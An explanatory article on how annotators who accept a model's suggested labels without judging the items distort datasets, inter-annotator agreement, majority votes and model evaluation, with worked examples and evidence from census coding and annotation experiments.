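# Annotators who copy a model's suggested label: detecting them and correcting the labels

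## Suggested labels and the two ways of accepting them

Data annotation means attaching labels to items, such as a topic to an email or an outline to each animal in a photograph, to train or test a machine-learning model. In model-assisted annotation, a model labels each item first, then a person (the annotator) sees that label (the suggestion) and keeps or changes it. The practice is much older than language models. Berzak, Huang and colleagues recount in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) that the team behind the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical markup, compared correcting an automatic tagger's output with labelling from scratch, and reported in 1993 that correcting was much faster and gave more consistent labels of higher quality. Treebanks for German, French and Arabic used the same method. Language models have since made the practice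 much more common. According to *DALL* (2026), a paper on labelling tools, people increasingly validate or correct a model's labels instead of producing them all themselves.

An annotator who accepts a suggested label may have judged the item and reached the same answer as the model, or may have left the suggestion in place without judging the item. The stored label is identical in both cases, which makes it harder to assess the quality of the labels or the model.

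### From suggestion to dataset

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 suggest tags from a list of 20 for each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Crowdworkers then read the excerpts and chose the tags they thought applied. Some saw the suggestions as a line of text below the excerpt and, to accept one, had to select it themselves. Others found the suggestions pre-filled, as coloured highlights on the answer options. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a tag counted as true if at least three of them chose it. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against these majority tags, which came from people who had seen its suggestions. They did this deliberately to measure the effect, but they expect it to become common in practice.

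The other use for such labels is training, where an acceptance can affect later models and the labels they propose. *SAM 3* (2025) describes how its team produced training data for a model that outlines every instance of a named concept in an image. In the first phase, a model proposed outlines and people accepted or rejected them. People also checked whether the outlines covered every instance, and manually corrected the images that failed. This phase produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team trained SAM 3 on those pairs and made it the new source of proposals. It also used the accept and reject decisions to train automatic verifiers, which took over part of the checking in the next phase, which added 122 million pairs. An outline that somebody accepted without looking would therefore have helped train both the model that proposed new outlines and the verifiers that checked them.

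Some organisations consult people only where the model's confidence is not high. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video-moderation system that accepts the model's label when the model is highly confident and otherwise has a person label the video. If the person and the model agree, the case closes. If they disagree, a second person labels the video and the majority label is used. Closing cases on agreement saves money, but if the first person can see the model's label and copies it, the case closes without further checking.

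### Silence as acceptance

Many deployed systems never ask for a label. For example, a classifier files an incoming email, and the recipient can refile it if the folder is wrong. A recipient who agrees does nothing, but so does one who is busy or has stopped using the system. *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the bank J.P. Morgan, takes this as its central case, in which the misfiled email stays in the inbox. If the organisation treats the silence as agreement, the classifier's mistake becomes a human-approved training label, and retraining on it can make the classifier worse.

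Spam filters raised the same problem earlier. A "report spam" button produces a label only when somebody presses it, and the operator assumes everything else was legitimate mail. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3 to 7% for people asked to classify messages, and suspect that labels inferred from an unpressed button are less accurate.

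One remedy is to look for signs that the person at least paid attention. Sorower, Slater and Dietterich (2015), in *Improving Automated Email Tagging with Implicit Feedback*, built an email program that predicted tags and logged when readers opened, replied to or moved a message, or saved an attachment. Once a reader had taken enough of these actions, or had corrected any one tag, the program treated the remaining tags as confirmed. Fourteen people completed the study, and on average they corrected tags on 16.3% of messages. The researchers then simulated users who corrected more or less often. Only 64% of the "confirmed" messages had the right tags when users corrected a fifth of messages, and only 74% did when they corrected four fifths.

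The tag predictor still improved when it trained on these confirmations. Noisy labels can be useful for training a model even when they are useless for evaluating it, which is why Cormack and Kołcz recommend training filters on naturally occurring labels, errors included, and evaluating the filters against more accurate labels.

### True labels and combined answers

All of this assumes a true label, the answer that counts as correct for an item. Someone has to establish that label, and their choice can change whether agreeing with the model counts as over-reliance. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared the same decisions on medical images with the original labels and then with an independent radiologists' standard. The new standard changed how the readers' behaviour was classified on five of the 27 images. On three of them, 101 instances of agreeing with the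 model changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance, and on the other two, 51 instances changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

A confusion matrix describes how an annotator or a model errs. It has one row for each true label, and the row lists the probability of each possible answer. An annotator whose row for "spam" is 0.9 and 0.1 labels nine in ten spam messages correctly and marks the other one as legitimate. The row for legitimate mail may be quite different, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

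The simplest way to combine several answers is to take the majority. The standard statistical alternative comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. Their method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It tallies each annotator's answers against that guess to get confusion matrices, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. For each item it yields a label posterior, the estimated probability of each possible true label given all the answers:

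posterior of label *l* ∝ (frequency of *l*) × (product, over annotators, of the probability of the answer each one gave if *l* is true)

The result can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 the rest. Two annotators answer 1 and a third answers 2. The two who answered 1 also wrongly give that answer on 40% and 30% of true category-2 items. The third recognises category 1 nine times in ten, so an answer of 2 from that annotator is strong evidence against category 1. Multiplying each category's share of items by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 1 therefore has a probability of 0.11, even though it won the vote.

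The multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one source's answer gives no information about another's. Annotators who agree often because they are all good don't violate this condition, but annotators who tend to make the same mistakes do. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three language models as annotators, two of which share much of their training data and their prompts. A method that assumes independence counts the agreement of those two as two pieces of evidence, and it picks the wrong label even when it starts from each model's exact error rates. When the video-moderation team considered adding a second or third model to the vote, it found that the extra models mostly repeated the first one's label, so their votes added little. The answers of human annotators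 who have never met can be dependent in the same way if they all saw the same suggestion.

### Agreement, anchoring and copying

The simplest reason for accepting a suggestion is honest agreement, where the annotator judged the item and would have given that label anyway. An annotator's acceptance rate, the share of suggestions they leave unchanged, includes these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust in AI advice, notes that observed acceptance does not show whether a person relied on the advice or happened to reach the same conclusion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer given that their own answer was different, so reliance is undefined when the two answers match. Applying this definition requires the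 person's own answer from before they saw the suggestion, which an ordinary annotation log does not contain.

In anchoring, the annotator considers the item but starts from the suggestion and ends up closer to it than they would have without it. Berzak and colleagues tried to isolate this effect in grammatical annotation. Their reviewers, five students with months of training and practice, checked an automatic parser's analysis word by word. Each line ended in a # mark that the reviewer had to delete to approve it, so leaving a line alone did not count as approval. The finished annotations still leaned towards the output of whichever parser the reviewer had been correcting. A hurried reviewer can delete a # without reading the line, so this requirement makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out.

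An annotator who copies returns the suggested label without judging the item, either by clicking "accept" or by leaving the suggestion unchanged. The common term "automation bias", which *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) explains as a tendency to over-rely on automated decisions, covers both anchoring and copying. The difference matters when repairing a dataset, because an anchored label still carries some information about the item, whereas a copied label carries only what the suggestion already contained.

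### The mixture model

Lockhart and colleagues put copying into a form that one can calculate with. For each item, with probability ε, the annotator returns the suggestion. Otherwise, with probability 1 − ε, the annotator gives a careful label, meaning a label that comes from judging the item, right or wrong, without regard to the suggestion. If π(*l*, *m*) is the careful confusion matrix, the probability of giving answer *m* to an item whose true label is *l* is

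- ε + (1 − ε) π(*l*, *m*) if *m* is the suggestion,
- (1 − ε) π(*l*, *m*) if it is any other label.

The paper calls ε "busyness", which it describes as a charitable name. Its users were office workers who hadn't volunteered to label anything, and one who didn't respond might have been overworked, lazy or gone. The formula is the same in each case. "Copy rate" is a more neutral term that also fits paid annotators, whose job is to label.

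Lockhart and colleagues wrote this definition for simulated users, as the basis for an algorithm (SURF) that estimates ε and the true labels together. It is an assumption about behaviour rather than a finding. It gives each annotator the same copy rate for easy and hard items, and it does not account for anchoring. It is still useful because it specifies exactly how copying changes the data.

A small example will serve from here on. Two labels are equally common. The model is right on 80% of items, whichever label is true. Careful labels are right on 90%, whether or not the model is right. The annotator's copy rate is 50%. Out of 1,000 items, the annotator copies 500 and judges 500:

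| | Copied | Judged, suggestion kept | Judged, suggestion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right (800 items) | 400 right | 360 right | 40 wrong |
| Suggestion wrong (200 items) | 100 wrong | 10 wrong | 90 right |

The annotator is right on 400 + 360 + 90 = 850 items, or 85%. Averaging the two sources gives the same result more quickly: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%. This accuracy is respectable and better than the model's own, and an organiser could not tell from it that half the work was never done.

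The annotator accepts 870 suggestions, an acceptance rate of 87%. Of these, 500 are copies and 370 are honest agreement, including ten honest mistakes that happen to match the model's. Reliance, as Guo and colleagues define it, is exactly ε, because the annotator returns the suggestion on half of the 260 items where a careful label would have differed from it.

The example also shows conditional independence failing. Given the true label, the annotator is wrong on 15% of items overall, but on 5% where the model's suggestion is right and 55% where it is wrong, so the annotator's answer depends strongly on the model's. If an organiser knows the accuracies of the model (80%) and the annotator (85%) and treats the two as independent, the product rule gives a probability of 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.03), about 96%, that a label they agree on is correct. In the table, 760 of the 870 labels they agree on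 are correct, which is 87%.

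## How many wrong suggestions people let through

The annotator in that example leaves 110 of the model's 200 wrong suggestions, or 55%, uncorrected. Statistical offices measured this share decades ago in real work where people made the suggestions. Respondents describe their occupation in words on a census form, and a clerk called a coder assigns each answer a number from a long list of categories. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) reports that error rates of 10 to 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry. Offices therefore had a second clerk check the codes. Statisticians call this procedure dependent verification if the checker sees the first clerk's code and decides whether to keep or change it. Model-assisted annotation is the same procedure with a model in place of the first clerk.

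Checkers tended to leave wrong codes unchanged. At Statistics Sweden, the national statistical office, Lyberg and his colleagues often used the rule of thumb that half of the wrong codes would remain after checking.

### The 1965 Swedish census

Statistics Sweden had more or less taken dependent verification for granted until results from the US Census Bureau made its staff doubt it. In 1967 they evaluated the verification of the 1965 census. They sampled verified forms from areas with about 70% of the population and had three especially skilled coders code each form again without seeing one another's answers. They counted a code as correct if at least two of the three coders gave it, and an expert settled the cases where all three differed. They then compared this code with the first clerk's code and with the code that remained after verification.

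Lyberg gives the counts for two of the four variables in one of the samples:

| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | one digit | three digits |
| Wrong codes before the check | 19 of 1,147 | 80 of 548 |
| Wrong codes after the check | 9 | 53 |
| Reduction | 53% | 34% |

The check removed about half of the errors on the easy variable and a third on the hard one, though the first figure is based on only 19 errors. Both figures are net reductions, because the errors counted after the check include wrong codes that a checker replaced with other wrong codes and any right codes that a checker changed to wrong ones. The checkers may therefore have noticed more errors than the reductions suggest.

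The "correct" codes were doubtful too. All three skilled coders agreed on the industry code in only 86% of cases. When they split two to one, a clerk's code that matched the minority choice was counted as an error, although it may have been defensible and the checker right to leave it. Lyberg concluded that the evaluation probably exaggerated how ineffective the check was. He was also disturbed by how often expert coders in the 1970 census contradicted themselves when they coded the same material twice, because the same people supplied the "true" codes for the evaluation.

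Even with these allowances, the check missed a large share of the errors, and it cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. By 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification, in which the second coder cannot see the first code.

### Who should code and who should check

Lyberg used the rule of thumb to argue that offices should have their stronger coders code and their weaker coders check, the reverse of the usual practice. Suppose an office has two equally large groups of coders, one that makes errors on 10% of items and one that makes errors on 20%, and either group catches half of the other's errors when checking. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 20% × 0.5 = 10% of the codes are still wrong after checking. With the roles reversed, only 10% × 0.5 = 5% are wrong. Planners suggested having the stronger group code for both the 1965 and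 the 1970 census, but managers seemed to resist the idea.

The example assumes that weaker coders are as good at checking as stronger ones. Lyberg thought the evaluations showed a fairly stable catch rate, though the rates for the two variables above differ a good deal. The argument still works if weaker coders are somewhat worse at checking. If strong checkers catch half of the errors, both orders would leave 10% of the codes wrong even if weak checkers caught none in the reversed order. For the usual order to leave only 5% wrong, strong checkers would have to catch three quarters of the errors.

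In model-assisted annotation the model codes first, so the same arithmetic gives a quick estimate of the damage:

share of labels with a surviving model error = (model's error rate) × (share of wrong suggestions left standing)

If a model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 items, annotators see 500 wrong suggestions. If they fail to correct half of them, 250 errors remain, or 2.5% of the labels. At the same miss rate, a model that is wrong on 20% of items would result in 1,000 remaining errors. Halving the model's error rate therefore removes as many of these errors as halving the share that annotators miss, provided that annotators don't become less watchful as errors get rarer. The estimate leaves out the errors that annotators add by changing correct suggestions.

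Whether 250 wrong labels matter depends on how the labels are used. Lyberg observes that coding errors tend to cancel out in overall tables, because some people are wrongly left out of a category while others are wrongly put in it. The errors do more harm when someone later selects only a few categories. In his example, researchers select miners, stone-cutters and house-painters from a census file for a health study. Some of the people they select have other occupations, which is a nuisance. Worse, they miss many real miners who were given wrong codes.

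Errors from a single model are less likely to cancel out, because a model can make the same mistake on every item of the same kind. Beck and colleagues cite work by Fort and Sagot on grammatical tagging, in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they started from a machine's output than when they worked without it.

### Later evidence on checkers

Later work supported the Swedish rule of thumb. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that checkers missed at least 50% of coding errors. It also covers a different survey job, in which field workers called listers visit an area and correct a list of its homes. Listers added 81% of the homes missing from the list, so they missed 19%. The share that people miss evidently depends on the task, so half is only a starting point for a project without its own figures.

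A lister who fails to add a home might also have overlooked it without a list, for example because its entrance is behind a shop. To separate such oversights from the list's influence, Eckman (2010), in *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, deleted some homes from the lists and added entries that didn't belong. She then compared what listers recorded when they updated these lists with what listers recorded when they started from nothing. Those who updated a list tended not to correct either kind of error. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* describes the same tendency as a bias towards confirming the initial list.

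Eckman also found little evidence that the omissions would substantially change the estimates from surveys that used the lists. The listers' errors appeared to be somewhat random across kinds of household and person. An organiser cannot count on a model's errors being random in this way, for the reason given above.

In all of these studies the checkers were reviewing other people's work, and they might treat a model's output differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing teachers identical student work with a wrong score and attributing the score either to an AI or to another teacher. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger for overly harsh scores when they were attributed to an AI. For overly lenient scores, the attribution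 made no significant difference. Rates from human coding may therefore somewhat understate how many wrong AI suggestions people let through, at least for some kinds of error.

Experts also let wrong suggestions through. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. They objected to 44% of the planted errors, a little below the Swedish rule of thumb, and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than the false negatives (40%).

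### An experiment with planted errors

In the largest of these experiments on AI suggestions, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. A statement above each table gave a figure, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the person had to say whether it was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 its purchased electricity, and Scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain.) The rules for a valid figure were printed at the bottom of every screen. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, and they modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Experts had already established the right answers.

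The researchers varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants were offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

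Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four had a wrong suggestion and three had a right one. The researchers recorded how often people accepted a wrong suggestion (undercorrection), how often they rejected a right one (overcorrection), and how often they made the right decision overall (accuracy).

**Required corrections.** People who had to type in a correction when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer, so they accepted more wrong suggestions but also more right ones. The preprint's abstract emphasizes the harm, stating that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The results are milder. In the simple comparison, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%, and the researchers describe a "weak tendency" to avoid the extra work. In the regressions, which controlled for age, sex, ethnicity,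 attitudes and time spent, people still made fewer corrections, but accuracy did not change. The abstract of the version Beck and colleagues published in 2026 again reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors without mentioning accuracy.

The effect on accuracy depends on how many suggestions are wrong. In this experiment, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. In a project where the model is usually right, a requirement that makes people accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, could raise accuracy while letting more of the model's errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge the suggestions and correct them, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create extra work for the person judging it.

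**Early errors.** People were not noticeably more careful after three wrong suggestions at the start, or more trusting after three right ones. The result was the same when the researchers left out everyone who had given the same answer on all ten tables. The researchers suggest that people may arrive with a firm opinion of AI that three examples cannot change, or may judge each table afresh.

**Bonus pay.** The bonus led to slightly more corrections but did not improve accuracy. Perhaps people were already doing their best. The bonus was also small, and nine in ten participants could not win it.

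The researchers measured participants' attitudes to AI rather than assigning them, using what looked like an unrelated survey a week before the experiment. People with a less favourable view of AI let fewer wrong suggestions through and were more accurate, although they also rejected more right ones. Regressions confirmed the differences in undercorrection and accuracy. In both abstracts, the researchers call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. In the preprint, they describe people who favoured automation as showing "dangerous overreliance". In the published version, they state only that these people accepted wrong suggestions more often, which is closer to what the experiment measured. Only 1,230 of the participants had taken the survey. The rest performed much like the people who favoured AI, and they are the better guide to an ordinary project,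 which hires whoever signs up.

The share of errors that participants caught depended much more on the kind of error than on the requirement or the bonus. They caught 82% of the numbers with a mistake such as two confused digits, about 77% of the numbers that were in the table but belonged to another year or scope, and only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for a valid figure.

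### Not looking and not knowing

A person who accepts a wrong suggestion may have copied it, or may have studied the table and misunderstood the rule. In the mixture model, if *q* is the probability that a careful label repeats the model's mistake, then

share of wrong suggestions left standing = ε + (1 − ε) *q*

In the running example, ε is 50% and *q* is 10%, which gives the 55% at the start of this section. An annotator who never copies, but whose careful labels repeat 55% of the model's mistakes, would produce the same figure. The annotator who copies needs a reason to look at the items, while the one who doesn't copy needs better instructions.

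A single miss rate cannot separate the two, but several miss rates can set a limit. If people copy at the same rate whatever the item, as the mixture model assumes, then the copy rate cannot be higher than the miss rate on the easiest errors. Participants in the experiment missed 18% of the digit errors, so they copied at most 18% of the time. Out of 100 planted errors of each kind, this gives:

| Kind of error | Missed | Copied, at most | Judged and missed, at least |
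|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong year or scope | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Breaks a rule | 69 | 18 | 51 |

Most of the missed rule errors therefore came from people who had judged the table and reached the wrong answer. This conclusion would fail if people gave up on hard tables and accepted whatever they saw, because the copy rate would then be higher on those tables. One table, from a BlackBerry report, gives some evidence against this. Its suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. 79% of people rejected the suggestion, which a copier would not have done, so at most 21% copied on this table.

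Beck and colleagues reach a similar view in a different way. They think few people were rushing or giving the same answer throughout, because accuracy varied so much from table to table. But these were paid volunteers with ten tables to check, and the researchers warn that the task may have been too short for tiredness to show. The low upper limit on copying is also weak evidence of how often someone would copy on their five-hundredth item, or how often an office worker who never agreed to label anything would.

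In the Swedish census, about half of the errors on relationship to the head of household survived the check, even though the variable was easy enough that the three skilled coders disagreed on only 5 of 1,152 cases. Inattention is a natural explanation, although the few mistakes that clerks make on an easy variable may well be on its oddest cases. For industry codes, not knowing the right code probably matters more than inattention. Lyberg describes an evaluation of the Swedish Labour Force Survey that looked for the main cause of each wrong industry code. Only about 24% of the errors were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the list of categories or the aids that coders used to apply it, and a checker working with the same list and aids could easily repeat them.

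The emissions experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, a limitation Beck and colleagues acknowledge. It can therefore show how many wrong suggestions people accepted, but not how many of those mistakes they would have made anyway or how much of the effect was anchoring.

### What response time predicted

Response times were of little use for identifying individual copied answers in the emissions experiment, even though copying takes less time than judging. People spent an average of 55 seconds both on tables they handled correctly and on those they got wrong. They spent 54 seconds on tables with a wrong suggestion and 55 on those with a right one. These averages do not rule out copying, because copied answers are correct when the suggestion is right and incorrect when it is wrong, so quick copies would lower the averages for both correct and incorrect answers.

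The results on time per person seem to conflict. Neither the total time a person took nor the time they spent on the instructions correlated with accuracy (the correlations were below 0.04). But when Beck and colleagues sorted people into four groups by total time and used these groups in the regressions, those who took longer were more accurate and let fewer wrong suggestions through, though they also rejected more correct ones. One possible reason is that an ordinary correlation is sensitive to extreme values, such as the time of a participant who left the page open during a break, and sorting people into four groups limits their influence. The regressions also adjust for attitudes and demographics.

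Time and accuracy were related differently across tables than across people. After the researchers excluded the two tables with by far the lowest accuracy, people did slightly worse on the tables that took longer, presumably because those were harder. People also sped up, from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the rest, which could reflect practice or waning attention. A fixed time limit for flagging suspicious answers would therefore fail to separate careless people from experienced annotators and people working on easy items. Comparing each person's time with other people's times on the same item, at a similar point in the job, would avoid most of this problem.

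## Why agreement with the model can pass for accuracy

Most organisers do not start with response times. The figure they usually have to hand is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the annotator's label matches the model's. In the mixture model, every copy is a match, and careful labels match the model's as often as they would have with no suggestion on the screen:

agreement rate = ε + (1 − ε) × (agreement of careful labels with the model)

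In the running example, the model and a careful label are both right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of items. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and because there are only two labels, they give the same wrong answer on those items. Careful labels therefore agree with the model on 74% of items. A copy rate of 50% raises agreement to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 87%, the acceptance rate found earlier.

The 74% understates the model's accuracy because the annotators' own mistakes reduce agreement, and the 87% overstates it because copied labels agree with the model even when it is wrong. Annotators who judge independently cannot agree with a model more often than it is right, provided it is right at least half the time. An organiser who knew that the model's accuracy was 80% would therefore see 87% agreement as a warning sign, but would have no need to estimate accuracy from agreement.

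Without that knowledge, 87% has an innocent explanation. If nobody copies and the model is right on a share *a* of items, careful labels agree with it on 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) of them, which comes to 87% when *a* is about 96%. Many combinations in between give the same figure:

| Model's accuracy | Copy rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 87% |
| 70% | 62% | 87% |
| 80% | 50% | 87% |
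| 90% | 28% | 87% |
| 96% | 0% | 87% |

Because the two labels are equally common and the errors are symmetrical, all five cases produce the same counts of each answer to each suggestion. Collecting more labels from the same annotator would therefore not tell the cases apart. Doing so requires known answers, labels given without suggestions, or a comparison of several annotators.

### What a majority vote does

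The usual remedy for careless annotators is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) dates to 1785, is the justification. If voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

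Copying breaks the independence, because everyone who copies on an item returns the same label. In the example, annotators leave 55% of the model's errors standing, so on the 20% of items where the model is wrong, each of them is right only 45% of the time. A vote of three is right if all three annotators are right (0.45³ = 9%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.45² × 0.55 = 33%), for a total of about 43%. Since each voter is right less than half the time on these items, the theorem works in reverse, and more voters make the result worse:

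| Annotators per item | Vote right where the model is wrong | Vote right on all items | Model's apparent accuracy | Apparent accuracy with no copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 85% | 87% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 88% | 91% | 78% |
| 5 | 41% | 88% | 92% | 79% |
| 11 | 37% | 87% | 93% | 80% |
| 101 | 16% | 83% | 97% | 80% |

Voting still removes random slips on the items that the model got right, so overall accuracy rises at first, peaking at 88% with five annotators. With more annotators, the losses on the model's errors outweigh the gains, and accuracy falls towards 80%, the model's own accuracy. Without copying, three annotators would have been right on 97% of items and five on 99%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which many voters follow one source, the group's decision reproduces it, and extra voters add little.

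The tipping point is the copy rate at which an annotator is right exactly half the time on the model's errors. An annotator gets such an item right only by judging it correctly, which has probability (1 − ε)*c* if *c* is the accuracy of careful labels. Setting this equal to 1/2 shows that more votes make matters worse on the model's errors whenever

ε > 1 − 1/(2*c*)

For *c* = 90% the limit is about 44%, just below the copy rate in the example. The limit falls as annotators become less accurate, to 37.5% at *c* = 80% and 17% at *c* = 60%. Even annotators who make no mistakes on their own cannot outvote the model's errors if they copy more than half the time.

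Voting theorists call this arrangement the "opinion leader" model. The leader picks an option, and each voter follows the leader with some probability and otherwise judges for themselves. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) restates a theorem that also covers more than two options. As the group grows, majority voting becomes almost certain to pick the right option if the probability of following is below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the margin by which voters, judging for themselves, favour the right option over any wrong one. With two labels, Δ is 2*c* − 1, which gives the limit above. With ten labels and careful mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the limit for *c* = 90% rises slightly, to 47%, because careful mistakes rarely add to the votes for the model's error.

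Majority votes can become less accurate well before the tipping point, because real projects have a handful of annotators per item rather than hundreds. Lockhart and colleagues simulated 15 users who gave feedback on a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was wrong half the time, and careful answers were wrong a quarter of the time. The majority vote was right on nearly every digit when nobody copied, on 96% at a copy rate of 20%, and on 86% at 30%.

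Copying a good model can make a majority vote less accurate, because the annotators' judgements are less independent. This harm can be easy to miss, because copying also raises each annotator's own accuracy. Suppose the model in the example were right on 95% of items. An annotator who copied half the time would be right on 92.5%, up from 90% when judging every item themselves. But a majority vote of three such copiers would be right on 96.4% of items, compared with 97.2% for three annotators who never copied.

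### Scoring the model against labels it suggested

Organisers often use the same votes as the answer key for scoring the model. In the example, three-person votes are wrong on about 121 of 1,000 items, and 115 of those wrong labels match the model's mistakes. The scoring therefore counts 115 of the model's 200 errors as correct, and the model appears to be 91% accurate. If nobody had copied, it would have appeared 78% accurate, slightly below its true accuracy of 80%. Adding annotators inflates the score further, although an organiser would normally expect it to make the answer key more reliable.

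The inflation also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose another model is right on 85% of items and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that suggested the labels. Against the same three-person votes it would score 77%, so the less accurate model would score 14 percentage points higher.

Berzak and colleagues observed a milder version of this with two automatic parsers, called Turbo and RBG. They took 360 sentences by learners of English and made three answer keys. For one, a person analysed each sentence from scratch and a colleague reviewed the result. For the others, people reviewed the output of one of the parsers. The scores give the share of words for which the parser found both the right grammatical link and the right name for it:

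| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human answer key, and each outscored the other on the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher on the other's key than on the human one, presumably because the parsers share some mistakes. Testing a different model on the labels therefore only partly solves the problem.

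Higher scores could also mean that the parsers had helped people find better analyses. To check this, the researchers had a fifth person rank the competing versions without knowing their source. These judges preferred the human key in 57 to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. The preference was strongest, at 74 to 85%, where a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser proposed. It fell to between 52 and 58% where both parsers had proposed the same analysis. At least part of the gain in score therefore came from reviewers approving the parsers' errors.

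### Why annotators may agree more and be right less

Organisers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. It is a poor one when they have all seen the same suggestion. In the running example, copying affects accuracy and agreement as follows:

| Copy rate | Each annotator right | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 82% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 82.5% |
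| 80% | 82% | 91% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% |

A little copying lowers agreement, because one annotator copies a wrong suggestion that the other corrects. When both copy often, they mostly copy on the same items, so agreement rises while accuracy keeps falling. At a copy rate of 50% the two effects on agreement almost cancel, so an organiser watching only agreement would notice nothing. Karge's formula helps to explain why agreement is slow to rise. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two voters is the square of the probability of following, so following 30% of the time produces a correlation of only 0.09.

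Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for the agreement expected if annotators answered at random, but not for agreement caused by a shared suggestion from the model.

The early Penn Treebank experiment fits this pattern. According to figures quoted by Berzak and colleagues, annotators agreed on 92.8% of word tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they reviewed the tagger's output. The reviewed tags were also of higher quality, so some of the extra agreement may have been real improvement, but the agreement figures alone are not enough to tell how much.

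### When the labels retrain the model

Suppose the organiser trains the next model on the copied labels, and the model is exactly as accurate as those labels. In the running example, one annotator's labels are 85% accurate, so the next model is too. If annotators copy half of that model's suggestions, their labels are 87.5% accurate. Another round raises this to 88.75%, and accuracy continues to rise towards the 90% of careful labels. Copying slows the improvement but doesn't prevent it. However, a model that starts at 95% gets worse, falling towards the same 90%, because each round of training replaces some of its correct labels with the annotators' mistakes.

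*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes such loops in general terms. If people's labels are better than the suggestions they saw, successive models improve until people no longer add anything. If the labels are worse, successive models get worse too. A company that never checks labels against the truth cannot tell which is happening. Agreement can even rise while the model gets worse. In the example with the 95% accurate model, the agreement rate starts at 93%. If annotators come to trust the model more and copy 80% of the time instead of 50%, while the model's accuracy falls to 90%, agreement rises to 96%.

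Assuming that a model inherits the average accuracy of its labels understates the harm of copying, because models learn consistent errors more readily than random ones. Imagine an email classifier that always misfiles one kind of message. If annotators copy its suggestions 50% of the time, 55% of the labels for that kind are wrong. A new model that learns the most common label for each kind of message will make the same mistake, and so will every later model. At a copy rate of 40%, 54% of the labels are right, so the new model learns the correct folder and later copying reinforces it. The tipping point for voting therefore also appears with one annotator per message, because training on many similar messages acts like a vote.

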